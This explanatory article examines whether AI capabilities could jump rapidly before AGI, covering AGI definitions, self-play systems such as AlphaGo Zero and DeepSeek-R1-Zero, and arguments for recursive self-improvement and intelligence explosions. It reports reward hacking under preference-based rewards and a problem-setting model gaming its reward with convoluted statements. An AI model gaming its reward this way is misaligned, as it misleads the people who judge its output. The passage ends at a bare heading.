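# Rapid and unpredictable improvement in AI before artificial general intelligence

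## What the claim says and what it does not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that does at least as well as people at most or all intellectual tasks. Many forecasts expect progress to speed up sharply when AGI arrives, but some researchers think this could happen before then. They think AI systems could become far more capable within months, in ways nobody foresees, while still falling short of people at plenty of ordinary intellectual work. They base this on systems that improve by practising against themselves, with few or no human examples, and on AI that helps with the research behind the next AI. Opponents reply that such leaps would need general ability first, or that progress will stay more or less gradual regardless.

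Some people use AGI to mark the point when extreme risks begin, according to "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. If the big leaps come before AGI, anyone who waits for AGI before preparing will start too late.

### How developers build and measure a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Each model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These are random at the start of training, so the output is gibberish. The developer then runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a training program adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next piece more probable.

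The error on each guess is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right piece. The error is two bits when *p* is one quarter, one bit when it is one half, and zero when the model was certain of the right piece. Training lowers the average error over trillions of guesses.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that guessing the next word is a special skill because good guesses take considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Nobody programs the resulting abilities one at a time. Much of the worry about surprises arises because developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

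Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per piece of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest training run up to then, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Compute gets so much attention partly because money can buy it, and partly because a model's average error falls as compute grows, following fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws.

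A second kind of training, reinforcement learning, gives the model a task and a score instead of text to imitate. The model makes many attempts, and a checker scores each one, for example by running the code or comparing the answer with a known solution. The training program then makes the choices behind the better attempts more probable and those behind the worse ones less so. Nobody has to demonstrate the right method, as long as a person or a program can recognise success. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017 by playing against itself. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in games, mathematics and programming, which is one reason abilities grow so unevenly.

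Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal as well as the solution. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

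The set-up alone caused that 37-point gap, so a sudden rise in a published score can come from a better model, a better harness, or both. A model that scores 99.9% also has almost no room left to show further progress on that test. Both problems affect estimates of the speed of AI progress that are based on charts of such scores.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

"Before AGI" means little without a definition of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the September 2026 press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", and said he personally believed the company had achieved AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists.

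The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Many definitions have followed, and they differ on which tasks count and whose performance is the standard.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) treats whether Astra meets this definition as an open question, because OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, its own test of paid professional tasks. Morris and colleagues object to the definition itself, on the grounds that some parts of intelligence may have no clear price.

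Morris and colleagues distinguish performance from generality, which people tend to run together. Performance is how well a system does a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. One of the levels Morris and colleagues define, "Competent AGI", is the one they think closest to most people's idea of AGI. It requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. For English writing, "skilled" limits the comparison to adults who are literate and fluent in English. The September 2025 revision of the paper still listed this level as not yet achieved by any public system.

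*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as having at least the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

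GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on this scale, so no later mathematical advance can raise the total. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, adds nothing. The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, adds nothing either. OpenAI disclosed that solution within days of Astra's launch and credited it to a stronger internal model, then used Astra to formalise and verify the proposed proof. A system can therefore improve enormously at something important without coming any closer to AGI on a respectable definition of it. This part of the claim is true, and it doesn't depend on a theory of self-improvement.

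A definition at the other extreme makes the claim empty. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what matters for AGI and that the language models of the day already had it. If so, everything since 2023 has happened after AGI, and the claim cannot apply to current or future progress.

By most of the stricter definitions, AGI does not appear to have been reached, though the evidence lags behind the models. In spring 2026, before GPT-6, Benjamin Todd went through four prominent definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* and found that none was met. He wrote that models were still worse than almost anyone at managing a project that takes more than a couple of days or at learning from long experience. Some of that has surely changed, but Astra's results are still uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% in mathematics, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer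 and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success on ARC-AGI impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

A better test may come from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting each system's rank on ten mental faculties. This is a lower bar than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use, although both papers come from Google DeepMind. The test will also take time to develop, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking.

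So it is defensible to describe late 2026 as "not yet AGI" under the demanding definitions, but wrong under the loosest. Whichever definition is used, the question is whether a system with large gaps in its abilities can still improve rapidly and unpredictably, or whether it has to fill the gaps first.

### Rapid, discontinuous, unpredictable

These words describe separate properties, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. People who expect sudden progress tend to use the words as if the properties always occurred together.

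Improvement can be rapid and still predictable. Suppose a model can finish programming tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After a year, or three doublings, the model can finish eight-hour tasks. After two years it can finish 64-hour tasks, which are more than a week and a half of full-time work. This is rapid by any ordinary standard, but it is also smooth, and anyone who knew the starting length and the doubling time could have drawn the whole curve in advance.

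A discontinuity is a jump far above the level that the earlier trend implied for that date. Its size is best measured in time. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model that beats the trend by a factor of *k* has arrived 4 × log₂ *k* months early. A model that handles 64-hour tasks when the trend pointed to eight-hour tasks is ahead by a factor of eight, which is a year's progress in one release. On a trend that doubled every four years, the same factor would equal twelve years' progress. A jump of a given factor is therefore a smaller discontinuity when the trend is faster, and progress can be very fast without any discontinuity.

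Unpredictability depends on what forecasters could have known beforehand. Progress can be smooth and still hard to forecast. If nobody can tell whether an ability doubles every three months or every six, then in two years it could be anywhere from 16 to 256 times today's level, even though growth would be smooth at either rate. Outsiders can also predict a sudden leap, for example if a company announces that it will train its next model with thirty times the compute.

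A forecaster may predict a model's average score correctly and still not know which particular abilities it will have. Morris and colleagues note that discussions of AGI usually include the notion of "emergent" properties, meaning capabilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate. One ability can also matter more than the average. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing after determining that the model's hacking skills might reach the level the company calls "critical". The public could not have identified that particular concern from a composite score.

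A steep chart supports only the claim that improvement is rapid. Surprise at a new model shows that someone failed to predict it, but this is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it feels like, because that person may never have made a forecast.

### From Good's machine to a narrower one

The idea that AI might improve itself dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In a widely quoted passage, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design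 better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In Good's account, generality comes first, and in an extreme form, since the machine already beats everyone at everything before the explosion begins. But the argument needs the word "all" only to guarantee that the machine surpasses people at designing machines. A machine that did so but was hopeless at poetry and tax law could start the explosion just as well. Six years earlier, Good had written more loosely, only of a machine "good enough" to set to work on designing a better one.

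Later writers deliberately dropped the condition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones, which Todd lists. An AI that can do all of an AI company's coding comes before one that can do all of its research. An AI that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task comes later still. Todd thinks AI research might be automated before most other jobs.

AI companies have begun to talk in similar terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the state of AI in late 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", and added that this was not yet self-improving AI. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training was supervised with significant help from other models.

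The looser version depends on AI research being a separable skill. If research is mostly writing code and running experiments with clear scores, a system with uneven abilities could do it. If it also takes long-range planning, memory, and judgment about which problems deserve the effort, a machine able to do it may already be most of the way to AGI, and Good's stronger condition would apply after all. Both versions also assume that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going, which is a separate question.

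Participants in the present debate disagree mainly about what must be in place before AI can leap ahead. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect systems that learn from their own experience to go beyond what human examples could teach them. On this view, self-teaching is enough for fast jumps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom places the threshold at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and thinks a system with expert skill at certain key software tasks might cross it while remaining weak elsewhere. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a view that the threshold is generality, and that AI still lacks the flexible reasoning that lets people apply what they learn in one field to others. The economist Robin Hanson expects progress to stay gradual. To set off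 an explosion, he argues, a single AI would have to out-innovate the rest of the world's software developers combined, which he finds implausible.

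## Systems that teach themselves

The best evidence that self-teaching alone can produce a fast jump comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. It began by playing random moves and learned without human games, and nobody redesigned it during training. After three days, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

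In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built the program from a neural network and a search algorithm. Given a board position, the network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for certain loss to +1 for certain win. At the start of training, both outputs are random.

The search improves on the network's first guess. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that did well in earlier simulations, and moves it has hardly tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average score of every move that led there. Good moves therefore get more simulations. The moves' shares of the simulations form a new set of probabilities, *π*, which usually favour much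 stronger moves than *p* did.

The program chooses its move from *π* and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then settle the result, *z*, as +1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's first guess matches the result of the search. The network gradually learns to produce that result without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

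This works only if the network plays better with the search than without it, and the difference was large. After the longest training run, the network was rated 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with the search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Lee trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours of training, and played 4.9 million games against itself over the full three-day run. A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

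Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is the main argument for self-teaching, because human examples give a system a quicker start, but a system that only copies humans cannot detect their mistakes.

### The hours and the hardware

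*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general version, AlphaZero, which used almost identical settings for all three games.

| Game | Program to pass | Time to pass it | Full training run | Match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
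| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The team had reported a shorter time for Go, eight hours, in its preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

These are elapsed hours, with many chips working at once. During training, 5,000 of Google's AI chips played the games while another 16 updated the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Because thousands of games can run side by side, spending more on chips makes training faster. It would help much less in a field where each attempt means waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

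The improvement was certainly rapid, but it is less clear whether it was discontinuous. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly within the three-day run. Across releases, AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 in October 2015, AlphaGo Lee 3,739 in March 2016 and AlphaGo Master 4,858 in January 2017, so AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 was a modest step up from its predecessor. AlphaGo Fan, which had first learned from human games, was a bigger jump over the older program Crazy Stone, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) charted at about 1,900 in *AlphaGo Zero*.

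### What Go provides for free

Go has exact rules, so the search can work out correctly what each move does, even many moves ahead. Practice requires only computing time, and every game has an undisputed winner. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, because the opponent improves whenever the player does.

Most work lacks some or all of this. A manager cannot replay a bad quarter 25,000 times, and two competent people may disagree about whether a strategy worked. Even AlphaZero's generality was limited to its training method. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go. Board games show that a system can quickly pass human level in a closed world with perfect scoring, but they don't show how much other intellectual work is like that.

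A program can check answers in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and fixed rules scored them for correctness and format. The training program then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

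advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These advantages determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer.

The model's single-try accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its accuracy reached 86.7% when its most common answer out of several was counted. (Many accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-try result as 71.0%.) The model also began writing much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

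Part of the rise came abruptly, at training step 8,200 of 10,400. Accuracy and answer length both jumped because DeepSeek's researchers had just doubled the maximum answer length.

### Models that set their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still relied on problems written by people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that dependence by having one model both set the problems and solve them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. Running the code in Python shows whether the answer is right, so no person has to judge it.

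When the model sets a problem, its reward is 1 minus its success rate at solving that problem, or 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. A problem it solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875. This pushes the model to set problems it can only just solve, which challenge it at its own level as an equal opponent does in Go.

A 7-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's Qwen model raised its average on six mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 this way, though the method trained it only on code puzzles. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. The results depended heavily on the starting model. Across both subjects, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen gained about 13 points and a 3-billion-parameter one gained under 6, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 3.2. "Zero data" is therefore a little misleading. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters, these models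 had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford used self-play to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). One copy of the model tried to prove 3,323 target theorems. A second invented easier problems related to the unsolved ones, and a third, the Guide, scored those problems for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each.

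That comparison makes the small model look better than it should, because the model made eight attempts per target in every round, or about 1,600 in all, and trained on its successes. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, which never solved 1,346 of them. The self-play system solved almost 10% of those, though it also made more attempts. The gain is real but much less dramatic than AlphaZero's progress in four hours of chess training.

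The Guide was meant to prevent a common failure. Without it, the problem-setting copy earned rewards by writing convoluted statements full of clauses joined by "or". Such statements came to make up nearly all of its output, compared with fewer than 10% of the real theorems, and the prover learned little from them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found something similar when they varied the filter that decides which self-made tasks enter training. A strict filter kept training stable under every reward they tried, and no reward kept it stable without the filter. Somebody has to build such a safeguard for open-ended subjects, whereas the rules of Go keep practice relevant automatically.

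### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score could mean that the model now solves problems it could not solve before. It could also mean that it reliably solves problems it used to get right occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. For a problem that it solves with probability *q* on each try,

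pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Given 256 tries at each, it has a better than 99% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average accuracy on a single try rises from 2% to 45%, but it can no longer solve the second problem however many times it tries.

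Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but in mathematics the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The team also read samples of the reasoning and found that most of the base models' rare successes were not lucky guesses. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

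The "aha moment", when DeepSeek-R1-Zero began stopping to reconsider its own work, also fits this picture, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same behaviour in the base model before any reinforcement learning.

The way advantages are calculated gives a reason to expect such results. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about correctness from questions it cannot yet answer. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search could find a better move than the network would have chosen. A language model that only samples its own answers has no equivalent to that search.

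In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed that a little outside help can get a model past the point where reinforcement learning stalls. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is impressive for so few examples, but it depended on a teacher, so it gives little support to the claim that a system can do this alone.

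Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply more directly to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that pass@256 is biased against this kind of training. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further practice on that problem cannot raise the measure and can only crowd out rarer solutions to other problems. In their run, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised single-try accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

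Despite that decline, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, though it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training can only make failed approaches less likely, but this raises the probability of other approaches.

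This weakens the strong reading of Yue's result but does not overturn it. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has about a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the "newly solvable" problems may have been solvable before training. Evidence from the models' internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's choice of output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

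On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable, while adding some new ones just beyond what it could already do. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and trained them fairly briefly, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026.

The dispute also matters less to the claim about sudden leaps than it first appears to. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes about one job in 27,000. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of them. The second model may only be more reliable at the same steps, but the change would look like a new ability to anyone using it.

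### Tasks that no program can check

The gains carry over between some subjects. Zhao and colleagues' coding model improved its average mathematics score by 15.2 points after training on coding puzzles it wrote itself, whereas models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. But a program can check answers in both coding and mathematics, so this is weak evidence that gains would carry over to negotiation, history or management.

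DeepSeek's experience is less encouraging. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, and its training did little to improve its writing or its answers to open-ended questions. To make it a usable product, the company added worked examples and reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer. It used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps with rewards based on fixed rules.

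Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own work imperfectly, so AI systems may not need perfect checking either. They may well be right, and automatic judges of written mathematics have improved quickly. So far, though, their argument rests on an analogy with people, whereas the reward hacking has been observed in practice.

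### Why the gains level off

None of this is recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero changed only the numbers inside its network. The training formula, search procedure and network design stayed as DeepMind had written them. To get a stronger player, the team doubled the number of blocks in the network from 20 to 40 and had the search settings retuned. Bailey's team also had to step in. They watched a long test run, spotted the flaws in the invented problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions. AI is beginning to do that kind of work in systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, where it rewrites algorithms or its own code.

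With a fixed method, returns eventually shrink. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate *R* to an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80% and *B* = 1 reaches 50% at *C*mid. Tripling the compute adds 15 points, bringing the score to 65%, and tripling it again adds nine, bringing it to 74%.

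According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually plateaus only at far more compute than most training runs can use, and until then each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. Each further gain of that size therefore takes about twice as much additional compute as the last, whereas in a self-reinforcing process each gain would make the next one easier.

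Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that many self-play loops, which were supposed to produce new problems indefinitely, stall because the extra data they generate does not give the model more to learn. Their remedies include using a larger model and bringing in information from outside the loop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once there is nothing left to learn, further training behaves much like a model copying itself.

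A system that teaches itself can still plateau at an extremely high level. When DeepMind stopped its 40-day Go run, the self-taught system was rated 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Bailey and colleagues' fitted curve for their theorem prover levels off at 67.1% of the targets, most of which are formal versions of problems from grade school to undergraduate level.

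## The case that recursive improvement is the threshold

Self-teaching systems tend to level off until people come up with a better method. An AI that could invent better methods itself would not have to wait for people. Many researchers therefore think the threshold for rapid progress is skill in AI research. They think an AI expert at improving AI could sharply accelerate progress, even if it stayed poor at law, nursing or running a shop.

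### From seed AI to specialist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named this idea "seed AI". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky contrasted it with human culture, where knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed. A seed AI's discoveries could also improve the system that makes them.

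Yudkowsky did not think this removed the need for general intelligence. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He argued that a system has to understand how its parts work together to redesign itself usefully. A weak AI could understand only small parts, so programmers would make nearly all of the real improvements at first. But he thought the general intelligence required could be primitive, because an AI that perceived code as directly as people perceive shapes and colours might program better than people even with fairly little general intelligence.

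Nick Bostrom lowered the requirement further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a seed AI could start improving itself because it was intelligent across many fields, or because it had crossed a threshold in a single relevant one, such as computer science. It could be below human level in most respects and have only "a domain-specific talent for coding and AI research". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes this description and lists such a "self-improvement specialist" separately from AGI.

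A specialized AI could broaden its own abilities. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, one with strong research skills might use them to build social skills. Bostrom also thought the start of self-improvement could take people by surprise, because attempts to build AGI might fail almost completely until someone added the last missing component, and the system might then be able to keep improving itself.

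Bostrom qualified this argument in the same book. He wrote that building a machine that could amplify its own intelligence better than the rest of the world combined appeared to be as hard as building a fully general AI. He also warned that an AI specialized in engineering might need broad abilities to interpret requests and handle unforeseen faults. His argument makes it plausible that an intelligence explosion could start before AGI, but doesn't show how likely that is.

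### The argument in four premises

The general argument goes like this:

1. AI research is a limited set of tasks.
2. Researchers do most of these tasks on computers and can test the results.
3. Better AI does these tasks better.
4. Each gain speeds up the next by enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding further gains.

If all four are true, progress keeps accelerating once AI does the research, whatever the AI's weaknesses in other fields.

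Hardly anyone disputes that more capable AI does research tasks better. AI researchers also do most of their work on computers, which makes their field easier to automate than biology or chip-making. But their results may not always be easy to test. If an AI rewrites training code to run faster, a timer can confirm the gain almost immediately. A new training method, however, may help a small model and fail in a large one, and finding out could take weeks on thousands of chips. An AI can therefore practise speeding up code millions of times, but it will get few chances to learn which ideas still work in the largest models.

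The disagreement over whether AI research is a limited set of tasks is mostly about the tasks AI would master last. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. Research then goes ten times as fast, which would already be extraordinary, but it can't go any faster until AI takes over some of the remaining 10%. If AI does 99%, research goes a hundred times as fast. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, such as deciding which problems deserve months of effort.

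The most disputed premise is that each gain offsets the difficulty of the next, which rises because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals effort divided by the difficulty of making the system smarter. As an AI gets better at research, it adds to the effort. Progress accelerates only if effort grows faster than difficulty, and good evidence on whether it does is hard to get.

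Surveys show that AI researchers are divided over this argument. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer put the chance that a very similar argument is broadly correct at 41–60%, almost the same as in a 2016 survey. The researchers gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

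The survey questions were about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The answers therefore apply to Good's original order of events, in which generality comes first, and are only weak evidence about a specialized AI that starts the process earlier. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers still divided over whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible, and on what timescale.

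The subject has at least become respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others.

### Better software on the same chips

Software could keep improving even if the supply of chips stopped growing on the day AI took over AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their argument answers the objection that powerful AI needs powerful chips, and factories take years to build. They count the design of the network, the training method, the data and the tools around the model as software. They estimate that better software was already halving the computing needed for a given result about every six months.

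Eth and Davidson start with a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. They estimate that a leading company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and many millions within a few years. If each copy did the work of a top researcher, the company would have a much larger research staff than any in history. They guess that software efficiency might then double every month or two.

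The first such systems might be much less impressive. If a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies do only as much as a few thousand experts. But every improvement in efficiency reduces the computation this thinking takes, so the same chips would do the work of more experts.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on how fast the work gets harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary company whose chips can at first run one AI researcher. Each researcher writes one paper a month, and once enough papers accumulate, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

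| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The staff doubles each time, so progress slows down if the number of papers needed triples and speeds up if it rises by only half. If the number doubled, progress would continue at the same pace. In the accelerating case, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months, so it must break down at some point, and physical limits would slow real progress. Eth and Davidson think the evidence favours acceleration, though their estimates are very uncertain.

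Each doubling comes from ordinary improvements like those researchers already make, and only the time between doublings shrinks, so this process doesn't require a discontinuity. But if the company kept several generations of AI for internal use and then released the latest, the public would see years of progress at once. Eth and Davidson therefore want someone to monitor the systems that companies use internally, since rules based on the amount of computing would soon be out of date.

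Even if progress slows down, it could be alarmingly fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and each one after that takes 35% longer than the last, five doublings take about 300 days, which is a 32-fold improvement in under a year. An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, which is the premise researchers dispute most, but rapid progress before AGI does not.

Forethought considers two main obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. More efficient software would ease both by reducing the computing that experiments and training runs need. But training would still take time, and models of self-improvement can easily leave out this delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revises the AI Futures Project's model to reflect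 that software improvements take effect only after training, which lowered the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### Where generality comes in

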